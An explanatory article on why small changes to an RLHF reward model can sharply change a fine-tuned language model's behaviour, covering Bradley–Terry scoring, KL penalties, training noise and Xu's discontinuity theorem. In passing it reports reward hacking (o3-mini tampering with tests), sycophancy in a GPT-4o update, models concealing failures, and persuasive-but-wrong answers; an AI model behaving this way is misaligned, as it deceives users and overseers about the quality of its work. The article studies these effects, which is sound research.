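# Why small changes to a reward model can cause large changes in a fine-tuned language model

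## How does human feedback become a reward, and where does chance enter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Early uses of the method included control problems and text summarization. It became widely known in 2022, when OpenAI trained ChatGPT with it.

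A reward model can give almost the same score to two answers that differ in tone, method or candor about a mistake. A slight change in the scores, or a second training run with different random numbers, can then determine which kind of answer the finished model gives. Almost every stage of training involves a random draw or a choice that the developers could reasonably have made differently.

### From comparisons to scores

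Developers start with a pretrained model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Such a model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it filled in George W. Bush and then went on to Senate politics, internet gambling law and an international convention on plant varieties. Developers next use supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model to imitate good answers, about 10,000 of them in the classic recipe, and it learns to follow instructions in roughly the right format.

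Training a model to imitate human-written answers has limits. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that qualities such as tone, politeness and creativity rarely have one correct answer, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So developers sample answers to many prompts (33,000 for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT) and ask people which answer to each prompt is better. To build the reward model, they usually take a language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number.

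The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects those numbers to people's choices. If answers A and B have the scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

which is the logistic function of the score difference. Suppose r(A) is 2.0 and r(B) is 1.0. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73, so people should pick A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. Training runs this in reverse. It starts from the recorded choices and adjusts the reward model's weights to make them as probable as possible, by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability of each choice. With the scores above, a person who picks A contributes a loss of 0.31, and a person who picks B contributes 1.31.

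Adding 10 to both scores makes them 12.0 and 11.0, but the difference is still 1 and the probability is still 0.73. Adding the same constant to every answer's score for a prompt therefore has no effect on the predicted comparisons, and Liu and colleagues conclude that only score differences are identifiable from such data. Two reward models can fit the same comparisons equally well even if their raw scores differ greatly. Doubling the original scores, however, raises the difference to 2 and the probability to 0.88.

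Small differences in score are hard to learn. If A's score is only 0.1 higher than B's, the formula gives A 52.5% of the votes, and it would take about 1,600 votes on that pair for A's lead over an even split to reach twice its standard error. A reward model pools evidence across similar pairs, so it needs far fewer votes on each, but the order of two nearly equal answers is still the part of the scoring that the data determine least precisely.

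### What the training maximizes

Lambert introduces the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with a thermostat. The state is the situation at the moment of choice, here the room temperature. An action is an available move, here turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The action value, written Q, is the expected total reward from taking a given action and then following the policy.

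A language model fits this scheme in two ways. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, treat each token as an action and the prompt plus the text so far as the state. Lambert describes the simpler view, in which the prompt is the state and the whole answer is one action. Both set γ to 1, since an answer always ends and nothing is gained by favoring its early tokens. When the only reward is a single score for the finished answer, the simpler view is enough, and the action value of an answer is its reward. Xu (2025) keeps the token-by-token view with γ below 1 in *The Policy Cliff*, a mathematical analysis of how the best policy depends on the reward. In that setting, an optimal policy picks only tokens with the highest action value that any policy could achieve at each step.

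RLHF does not usually maximize the reward alone. Its standard objective is

maximize: expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The reference model is normally the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over answers the policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. The weight β sets how strongly this movement is penalized.

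Take a prompt with only two possible answers, scored 2.0 and 1.0 as before, and a reference model that gives each a probability of one half. Its expected reward is 1.5. A policy that gives the higher-scoring answer, A, a probability of 0.9 has an expected reward of 1.9 and a KL divergence of 0.37. At β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.04, so the objective rises to about 1.86. At β = 2 the penalty is 0.74 and the objective falls to 1.16, below the reference model's 1.5. Adding 10 to both scores again leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because it raises every policy's expected reward by exactly 10. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is imperfect. Without it, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may drift toward answers that exploit the reward model's errors. The objective has an exact mathematical solution, but developers only approximate it, and some recent training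 methods for reasoning models set β to zero, which removes the penalty.

The approximation works by sampling. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the higher-scoring ones. One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. As Shen and colleagues note, the division removes the scale of the reward. This makes a large difference for near-ties. Two answers scored 1.00 and 1.01 get the same adjusted values, −1 and +1, as two answers scored 0 and 1.

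### Learned and verifiable rewards

Developers don't need a reward model for some tasks, because a program can check whether a final answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests, and give a reward of 1 or 0. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 largely with these verifiable rewards, which are now standard for mathematics and programming.

A learned reward is a continuous number, so exact ties are rare, but near-ties are common. A verifiable reward leaves the choice among many answers undecided because it scores them exactly the same. Every correct answer earns 1, regardless of how the model reached it or what else it wrote, and every wrong answer earns 0, even if it states that the model could not solve the problem. A further weakness of learned rewards, which Tang, Chen and He (2026) stress in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*,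 is that the reward model learns from answers by earlier policies but has to score answers by the current one, which may be of a kind that was rare in its training data.

In practice, developers combine several rewards and must also choose how much weight to give each. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its ChatGPT models on signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the relative weights of these signals shape the models' behavior.

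### Measuring a change

Testing whether a small change in reward causes a large change in behavior requires a measure of each. Xu measures a reward change by the largest change in any single score (the supremum norm). If three answers scored 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 and now score 2.0, 1.1 and 0.45, the size of the perturbation, ε, is 0.1. A small ε guarantees that no score has changed much. But a large ε can be irrelevant, since adding 10 to every score gives ε = 10 and alters no preference. Anyone comparing two real reward models therefore has to remove such offsets first, for instance by subtracting each model's average score for the prompt.

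Xu measures the difference between two policies by their total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all answers, of the absolute difference between the probabilities the policies give to each answer. In the two-answer example, the reference model and the policy differ by 0.4 on each answer, so their distance is 0.4. The total variation distance is also the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of answers. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never give the same answer. Xu proves that when several answers tie for best, an arbitrarily small ε can move the optimal policy by a distance of one half or more.

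### Where chance and arbitrary choice enter

| Source | What can vary | Does the reward function change? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Who compares the answers, and what they choose that day | Yes |
| Reward model's base model | Which pretrained network the developers convert | Yes |
| Reward model's seed and data order | Random weights in the new output layer; the order of the comparisons | Yes |
| Policy's data order | The order in which prompts arrive | No |
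| Policy's seed | Any new random weights; the stream of random numbers | No |
| Sampled answers | Which answers the policy happens to produce for scoring | No |
| Numerical rounding | The order in which the hardware adds numbers | No, though computed scores can differ in their last digits |

Human preference labels are noisy. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use stored information about users, had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of them. When they had first called an answer only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases, which is hard to distinguish from chance in such a small sample. The Bradley–Terry model predicts near-random choices like these when two answers have close scores. In *TaP* (2025), a project on generating comparison data automatically, agreement between different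 people approached 80% on 300 samples. The tasks are too different to compare the two figures directly, but either one implies that a second round of labeling would produce a noticeably different dataset.

The choice of base model also affects the reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The Llama versions initially favored words about agency, while the Gemma versions favored words about community. Training on more preference data narrowed this difference, but the base model could still have a substantial effect after very large amounts of data. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, each family of reward models ranked its own base model's answers slightly higher than other reward models did.

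Training the policy adds randomness even after the reward is settled. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), the seed controlled the shuffling of the training data, the initial weights of a small add-on network trained in place of the full model, and the answers sampled during GRPO. Different sampled answers earn different rewards, and the resulting updates change which answers are likely in the next round. More sampling helps, but slowly. Tang and colleagues show that their bound on the error in estimating a policy's objective shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of prompts, and that sampling more answers per prompt can't make up for having too few prompts.

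Rounding is the least obvious source of chance. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains, (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the representable numbers just above 256 are two apart, so (256 + 1) + 1 comes to 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) comes to 258. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the split can depend on how many requests the machine is handling. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, can magnify the discrepancy. According to *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), a tiny numerical difference may change which subnetworks a token goes to. Most training systems also use one program to produce answers and another to update the weights,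 and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) points out that the two can compute quite different probabilities from identical weights.

### A changed reward and a repeated run

It is easy to confuse the effect on the policy of changing the reward with the effect of repeating the training run with the same reward.

Xu's analysis concerns the first. It compares the best policies for two slightly different rewards, without a training run. In a practical case from April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, then withdrew it within days. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had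 been holding the flattery in check. Because several things changed at once, we cannot tell from this episode how much the new signal contributed by itself.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) isolate the question of where chance enters in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* They trained a small language model on arithmetic puzzles with a verifiable reward for solving them and none for admitting failure. In one experiment, they kept the reward, seed and data order fixed and changed only how the hardware divided each batch of answers before adding up the results. In exact arithmetic, the updates would have been identical. Across six such configurations, the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 0.186 to 0.848, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 0.327 and 0.463. The results of all five repeats of the same setup matched bit for bit, so the outcome was reproducible,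 but it depended on a setting with no obvious connection to honesty.

Rerunning the whole pipeline with new labels or a new reward-model seed changes the reward, but it also restarts policy training, so the effects of the two are mixed. Training one policy on each of two reward models and comparing them has the same problem, because any difference might also have appeared between two runs on the same reward model. Separating the two explanations requires several runs per reward model.

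Measurement also adds some noise. Lambert reports that the standard deviation between repeated tests of the same checkpoint ranges from 0.16 points on PopQA, a test of factual recall, to 1.48 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Repeating the tests averages out this noise but doesn't reduce the differences between training runs. Lambert advises developers to exploit those differences by training the best few settings with several seeds and looking for the strongest model. A checkpoint chosen this way owes some of its strength to a lucky seed, so a rerun with a new seed will probably score somewhat lower.

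## Why can a tiny change in reward change the best behavior completely?

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a prompt at 0.800 and 0.799. A policy that maximizes the expected score, with no KL penalty, always gives the first answer. After the developers retrain the reward model, the first answer still scores 0.800 but the second scores 0.801, so the best policy now always gives the second answer. Only one score changed, and by only 0.002, yet the total variation distance between the two policies is 1, the largest possible.

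By the original scores, the new policy earns 0.799 instead of 0.800. The loss would be 0.001 whether the two answers differed by a comma or the second concealed an error that the first disclosed. When the reward changes only slightly, the best policy can lose only a little reward, but its behavior can still change greatly.

### From scores to the best action

Xu traces how a change in reward affects the action values, then the set of best actions, and then the policy that chooses among them.

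If no reward changes by more than ε, no optimal action value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ). An action's optimal value is its immediate reward plus γ times the best value available at the next step. Let D be the largest change in any optimal action value. The immediate reward contributes at most ε to D and the next step at most γD, so D ≤ ε + γD, which rearranges to D ≤ ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, a change of 0.001 in the reward for every token changes no optimal action value by more than 0.01. At γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.1.

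This formula divides by zero at γ = 1, the usual setting for language models. But answers have a maximum length, and for answers of at most H tokens the same reasoning gives a limit of Hε. If only the finished answer receives a score, as in the opening example, the limit is ε, and all the formulas below hold with 1 in place of 1/(1 − γ).

The set of best actions is less stable. Suppose three answers score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. A small change in the scores may preserve the tie for best or break it in favor of either answer, but the third answer can't become best as long as each score changes by less than 0.15. A small enough change never adds a clearly worse action to the set, a property called upper hemicontinuity. Lower hemicontinuity would require every best action to remain best, or to have a best action close by, after a small enough change. That condition fails here, because raising the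 first score by a millionth removes the second answer from the set.

The effect of a small change in reward depends on whether actions tie for best. Xu proves that if every state has a single best action under the original reward and all nearby rewards, the optimal policy varies continuously with the reward. A language model chooses from a finite vocabulary, so its choice can't change by a small amount, and continuity therefore means that the optimal policy doesn't change at all. If two or more actions tie for best in some state, the optimal deterministic policy is discontinuous at that reward.

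The proof works backwards from the action values. Suppose actions a₁ and a₂ tie for the highest value at some point in a text, and the policy picks a₁.

1. Add a small amount δ to the value of a₂ and nothing to the values of the other tied actions. Xu does this with a "bump function", which equals 1 at a₂, 0 at the other tied actions and something between 0 and 1 elsewhere. With a finite vocabulary it can simply be 0 everywhere except at a₂.
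2. Find the reward that would produce these new values, by subtracting from each action's value γ times the best value at the next step. This reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)δ.
3. Compare a₂ with the alternatives. It now leads the other tied actions by δ, and no action that was already worse has gained more than it has. So a₂ is the only best action, however small δ is.

As δ shrinks toward zero, the reward converges to the original one, but the policy doesn't converge to the original policy, because it picks a₂ for every positive δ and a₁ only at δ = 0.

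The jump remains even if the policy splits its choice evenly among the tied actions. With m tied actions, each starts with probability 1/m. After the bump, one of them has probability 1, so the total variation distance between the two policies is (m − 1)/m. That is 0.5 for two tied actions, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred.

Xu extends the theorem to several rewards by treating them as a weighted average with fixed weights that sum to 1. If no component changes by more than ε, neither does the average, so combining rewards doesn't amplify a change. But averaging can create ties that none of the components has. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, and another scores 0.5 and 0.9. At equal weights, both average 0.7. If the weights move to 51% for helpfulness and 49% for safety, the averages become 0.704 and 0.696, so the best policy always gives the more helpful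 answer, and if those weights are reversed, it always gives the safer one.

### How much change the best answer can withstand

When there is a clear winner, the same bound on action values works in its favor. Let g be the reward gap, measured in action values. Each of the two leading values moves by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the gap shrinks by at most twice that. The best action therefore keeps its place as long as

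ε < (1 − γ)g / 2

This stability radius appears in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022), a study of learning under constraints. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards. In the opening example, the gap is 0.001 and the radius is 0.0005, so the change of 0.002 was four times the radius and the guarantee did not apply. With a gap of 0.05 between finished answers, the best answer stays the same under any change below 0.025. In the token-by-token view with γ = 0.99, the limit for the same gap is only 0.00025. These are worst-case limits, so a larger change may also leave the best behavior unchanged.

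*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) shows that if action values change by at most ε, the best action can change only in states where it leads the second-best by 2ε or less. In principle, developers can use this to identify the prompts at risk. If retraining the reward model changes no score by more than 0.02, the best answer stays the best on every prompt where it leads by more than 0.04.

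For text, the closest competitor to any answer is probably a paraphrase of it, so the gap between the top two answers is tiny on nearly every prompt, and most of the resulting changes in the best answer don't matter. A more useful gap is the one between the best answers of two different kinds, such as answers that admit a failure and answers that hide it. If the best answer of the first kind leads by g in final score, any change below g/2 leaves the best answer within that kind. Developers can only estimate this gap from samples, because nobody can list all possible answers.

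The guarantee for reward does not require a gap. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) includes a short proof that a policy optimal for the changed reward loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) under the original one. Changing the reward function alters any fixed policy's total by at most ε/(1 − γ). The change can lower the old best policy's total by that much and raise the new best policy's total by the same amount, so the new policy can be worse under the original reward by at most twice that amount. In the opening example, the bound is 0.004 and the actual loss is 0.001.

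This regret bound explains how average reward can stay nearly constant while unrewarded traits change a lot. Suppose ten answers tie for best, and five of them admit that the model was unsure. A policy that chooses evenly among them admits uncertainty half the time. If the reward for one answer rises slightly, the best policy always picks that answer, so it admits uncertainty either always or never. Its average reward barely changes, so a developer who watched only the reward would see nothing unusual. Honesty also varied much more than puzzle-solving in Feng and colleagues' runs, but the reward was the same throughout, so those runs illustrate how little the reward constrained honesty and don't test Xu's theorem.

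### The best policy as a corner

The jump also has a geometric explanation. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use it in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* to study the effects of training on an imperfect reward. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. These points fill a convex polytope, a flat-faced solid, possibly in very many dimensions. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies. For a single prompt with three possible answers, the polytope is a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always gives one particular answer.

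Expected reward is a linear function on this solid. If we turn the solid so that reward increases straight upward, the best policy is the highest point, which is normally a single corner. When several policies tie for best, a whole edge or face is level at the top, and even a tiny change in reward can tilt it so that one end is highest.

Which behavior is best depends only on the direction of the reward, after removing the parts that no policy can influence, such as a constant added to every score. Karwowski and colleagues prove that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when the angle between their remaining parts is zero. If the opening example had a third answer that scored 0.2 before and after retraining, the retraining would rotate the reward by about 0.17 degrees and change the best corner. Without the third answer, the same retraining rotates the reward by 180 degrees,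 because the direction then depends only on which of the two scores is higher. ε is 0.002 in both cases, so whether a reward change counts as small can depend on the measure.

Karwowski and colleagues demonstrated the effect with two states and two actions. They trained policies on rewards at different angles from the true reward and found that beyond a critical angle, the policy "snaps to a different endpoint".

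*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that neighboring corners of a closely related polytope differ in the action taken at just one state. Even one such difference can matter for text, because the state may be the start of an answer, where a different first token can lead to a different method or a refusal. When all the policies on a face have the same expected reward, a slight change in reward can also move the best policy from one side of the face to the other, changing the action in many states at once.

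Karwowski and colleagues also prove exactly when a reward within a given angle of the original can reverse the ranking of two policies. A reversal is possible when the policies' difference in reward, divided by the distance between their points in the polytope, is below a threshold set by the angle. So if two pairs of policies have the same difference in reward, the pair whose policies behave more differently is easier to reverse, because a small reward change can add up over all the states in which they act differently.

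### Are ties too rare to matter?

One objection is that real-valued scores almost never tie exactly. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* relies on this by adding a little random noise to the rewards so that, with high probability, one policy is better than all others by some margin. Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, make a similar point about training agents for many related tasks. In their example, an agent on a grid receives a reward of c times its horizontal position. It should go right whenever c is positive and left whenever c is negative, so the best policy changes only at c = 0. They describe the relationship between rewards and best policies as "piece-wise continuous with sparse discontinuities", and add that they could contrive exceptions but have not seen any in practice.

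The objection fails for verifiable rewards, because all correct answers get the same reward. Xu points out that the action values then tie too, so many different tokens are equally good at each step. Random noise would break these ties, but the noise would then determine which token is best, and the gap between the best token and the next best would be small. The gap that the 2022 study guarantees is inversely proportional to the number of states and to the square of the number of actions, which is ten billion for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

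For learned rewards, the objection is right about exact ties, but a near-tie is enough for a small change in reward to change the best behavior. In the grid example, c = 0.001 is safely away from the discontinuity only if c can't change by more than 0.001. The risk depends on how large the gap is compared with the changes that retraining typically causes.

Suppose the best answer scores 0.05 higher than the second-best, and retraining adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each score. The difference between the two noise terms has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.141. The order flips if this difference exceeds 0.05, or about 0.35 standard deviations, in the wrong direction, which happens 36% of the time. Two independently retrained reward models would disagree about which answer is better 46% of the time.

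| Gap between the two answers | Chance of a flip, independent noise | Chance of a flip, noise with a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 8% | under 0.001% |

The last column covers the case where a reward model makes similar errors on similar answers, so the errors largely cancel. Adding competitors makes the best answer more likely to lose first place. If ten answers all trail the best one by 0.05 and the noise is independent, the best answer loses first place about 81% of the time. These noise levels are illustrative, and real reward models may be more or less noisy.

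### Which way does the policy jump?

Xu proves that if a harmful answer ties for best, some arbitrarily small change in reward makes it the only best answer. The proof constructs that change deliberately. An equally small change could favor a tied harmless answer instead, and the theorem doesn't show that either change is more likely. If k of m tied answers are harmful and noise in the reward is equally likely to make any of the m the best, a harmful one wins with probability k/m. This probability is zero if the tied answers are just different wordings of the same harmless answer.

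The danger therefore depends on which behaviors have nearly equal rewards, and we can't determine that from the mathematics. It also depends on the kind of change. Retraining with a new seed may act somewhat like random noise, but adding a reward for user approval shifts rewards in the same direction on every prompt.

Karwowski and colleagues' simulations give a rough idea of how often a wrong reward does damage in simple settings. They drew random pairs of rewards for small artificial environments, treated one as the true reward and trained on mixtures of the two. In 19.3% of the experiments, optimizing as far as possible left the true reward lower than it had been earlier in training. Many of the training rewards were far from the true one, so even a large error usually did no harm of this kind in these environments. But random rewards in artificial environments may have little in common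 with a reward model's mistakes.

### Incomplete rewards and tie-breakers

Xu uses the term "clever slacker" for a model that gives correct answers but ignores the user's other instructions, or reaches its answers by a shortcut. The accompanying proposition splits the true reward into the part used in training and a missing part. Suppose the policy reaches a point where one of the best actions by the training reward would earn more of the missing reward than the policy earns on average from there. Then the policy is not optimal for the true reward, because switching to that action would gain some of the missing reward without losing any training reward.

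For example, a user asks for a result as a table, but training rewards only correctness. A correct table and a correct paragraph both earn 1, though the table is worth an extra 0.2 to the user. A policy that picks each half the time has a true reward of 1.1, and one that always gives the table has 1.2, but both earn 1 in training, so training doesn't favor either.

This result doesn't involve a small perturbation, since the missing part of the reward could be 0.2 or 200, and it doesn't involve a jump. The proposition also doesn't explain why a model would ignore an instruction when following it wouldn't lower the reward. Xu writes that the policy takes the path of least resistance, but a tie in reward gives no advantage to the easier answer. If models do favor the easier answer, something else must be the cause, such as which answers the model already tended to produce.

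The tie-breaker proposition uses the discontinuity. When two actions tie, for any ε > 0 there is a reward within ε of the original that makes the developer's preferred action strictly better. The proof uses the same bump, scaled to ε/(1 + γ). In theory, a bonus of even 0.0001 for tables is enough to make the best policy give a table every time. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, a bonus below 1 can't make a wrong answer better than a correct one. But a model is often unsure which answer is correct, and then even a modest bonus may outweigh some loss of accuracy.

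Xu's main example of a tie-breaker is Aggarwal and Welleck's 2025 method for controlling the length of a model's reasoning. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.0003 for each token the output is over or under the length requested in the prompt. The trained models learned to match the requested lengths, and at equal lengths they solved more mathematics problems than a baseline that cut off the reasoning at a limit.

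The penalty is tiny per token, but it adds up. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, and missing it by about 3,300 cancels the entire reward for a correct answer. Extra reasoning that raised the chance of success by ten percentage points would lower the expected reward if it ran more than about 330 tokens past the target. The experiment is good evidence that an added reward can select among correct answers, but it doesn't test whether a very small one could do so.

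### Which studies involve a small change?

Xu uses the theory to reinterpret several other published experiments, but most of them involve an incomplete reward rather than a small change in reward.

In one experiment, OpenAI researchers trained versions of the reasoning model o3-mini on programming tasks. When a weak grader checked only whether the tests passed, the model learned to tamper with the tests, and the rate of attempts reached nearly 80%. With a stronger grader that penalized tampering, it didn't learn to cheat. This fits the clever-slacker account, since the weak grader omitted something the developers cared about. But the two graders differ enormously on the answers that matter, because the stronger one penalizes tampering that the weak one gives full reward.

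Fu and colleagues' 2025 study of instruction following compares models before and after training for mathematical reasoning, not models trained on two different rewards. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of answers that met all of the user's constraints fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. Xu attributes the decline to a reward for correctness that omitted the constraints. This is plausible, but the same numbers would result if following the constraints made the problems harder to solve. In that case, following the constraints and ignoring them would not earn equal reward.

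A third example concerns answers that persuade people without being right. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that after RLHF, human evaluators rated a model's performance 9.4 points higher, although its true performance had fallen by 1.8 points. Xu suggests that a flawed reward may have made the policy jump from a faithful style to a persuasive one. Wen and colleagues didn't compare two slightly different rewards, so their results can't show whether the policy jumped or drifted gradually toward what the evaluators liked. An online critique, *Is the evidence in language models learn to mislead humans*, also disputes the result, calling the effect sizes "likely significantly inflated" because of problems in the experimental setup. The critique doesn't repeat the human evaluations, and it still considers the underlying risk plausible.

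The experiments on data mixtures are harder to classify. Liang and colleagues (2025) trained image-and-text models on data from several domains, each with its own verifiable reward. Removing a single dataset shifted performance substantially on several tests. Xu treats removing a dataset as a change in the combined reward, but acknowledges that the size of the change is unknown and that the results are only suggestive.

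Xu's own training experiment is the only evidence in the paper that comes from deliberately making a small change in reward and observing the effect. The experiment slightly modified one of three reward models. Xu concedes that the theory has not yet been systematically tested in experiments, and that it compares exactly optimal policies, whereas real training approaches them through many noisy updates.

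## Does a penalty for straying from the starting model prevent the jump?

Xu's discontinuity theorem is about policies that maximize reward alone, and the discontinuity disappears when the objective includes a KL penalty. In the earlier example, two answers score 0.800 and 0.799. If the reference model gives each answer half the time, the best policy at β = 0.1 gives the first answer 50.25% of the time. If retraining raises the second score to 0.801, that share falls to 49.75%, whereas without the penalty it would fall from 100% to zero.

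Most of the reversal returns when β is smaller. At β = 0.001 the share falls from 73% to 27%, and at β = 0.0001 it falls from 99.995% to 0.005%. The policy still varies continuously with the scores, but a change of 0.002 is large relative to such a low β.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the best policy π* has an exact formula, known as exponential tilting:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

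Here π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for answer y, r(y) is the answer's reward, and Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β[log π*(y) − log π_ref(y) + log Z]. Substituting this into the objective for any policy π, the terms with π_ref cancel and leave

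objective = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. Each probability in π* is a continuous function of the scores.

Suppose two answers score 2.0 and 1.0, and the reference model gives each half the time. With β = 2, the best policy's odds of giving the better answer are e^0.5, or 1.65 to 1. It gives that answer 62% of the time and reaches an objective of 1.56, slightly above the reference model's 1.5. With β = 0.1, the odds are e^10, or about 22,000 to 1.

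*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) also proves that the optimum is unique, but from the concavity of the objective. It adds that every answer the reference model can give keeps a nonzero probability. The paper treats this as a guarantee against mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving one or a few answers. But a nonzero probability can be so small that no one ever sees the answer.

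Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that the best policy depends on the reward and β, the penalty's weight, only through their ratio. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so we can't call a β of 0.01 weak or strong without knowing the scale of the rewards. GRPO complicates this further by dividing each prompt's scores by their standard deviation, which is 0.005 for answers scored 1.00 and 1.01. If the algorithm applies the penalty separately, without rescaling it, the penalty on that prompt is about 200 times weaker relative to the reward than it would be if the scores weren't rescaled.

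### How far the best policy can move

Xu proves a bound for entropy regularization, a related method that adds a bonus for spreading probability over many actions. If no reward changes by more than ε, the total variation distance between the old and new best policies at any step of the text is at most

ε / (2α(1 − γ))

where α is the weight of the bonus. The action values now include future bonuses, but they still change by at most ε/(1 − γ). The policy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(action value/α), and Xu shows that changing the values by at most D moves this distribution by at most D/(2α).

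With ε = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and α = 1, the limit is 0.05. With α = 0.01 it is 5, which guarantees nothing because the distance can't exceed 1. The bound also covers only one token choice at a time, and small differences can add up over an answer of several hundred tokens. Another drawback is that the bonus makes the policy give some probability to actions with lower rewards.

For whole answers and a KL penalty, a bound follows directly from the tilting formula. Take any set of answers, such as all those that admit a mistake. The odds of this set under the best policy are a ratio of two sums of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β), one over the answers in the set and one over all the others. If no score changes by more than ε, each sum changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/β). In the worst case one sum grows by that factor and the other shrinks by it, so the odds change by a factor of at most e^(2ε/β). Such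 a change has the largest effect on the probability when it runs from just below even odds to equally far above them. The probability then moves by

tanh(ε / (2β))

No set of answers can gain or lose more probability than this, so it also limits the total variation distance. This limit doesn't depend on the number or length of the answers. It is close to ε/(2β) when ε is much smaller than β, and close to 1 when ε is several times β.

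The table shows what happens when several answers tie and one of them gains 0.1 in reward. The last column gives the limit for any reward change with ε = 0.1.

| β | New share of an answer that had 50% | New share of an answer that had 1% | Limit on total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 2.7% | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 99.6% | 0.9999 |
| 0.001 | over 99.999% | over 99.999% | 1.00 |

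The penalty also changes which scoring errors matter. Without it, the best policy gives only the top-scoring answer, so an error on one paraphrase can determine which answer that is. The penalty makes the share of each kind of answer depend on a sum over all its paraphrases. If the penalty weight β is large compared with the errors, independent errors on thousands of paraphrases mostly cancel. An error shared by all the paraphrases doesn't cancel, and if it raises their scores by δ, it multiplies the odds of that kind of answer by e^(δ/β). If β is much smaller than the errors, a few top-scoring paraphrases dominate the sum, so independent errors no longer cancel.

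### How reward differences grow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, analyze the best policy by comparing two answers at a time. Z cancels, which leaves

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

A linear difference in reward therefore becomes an exponential difference in probability. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and one has a reward 0.1 higher, that answer becomes e^100, or about 10^43, times more likely than the other at β = 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used.

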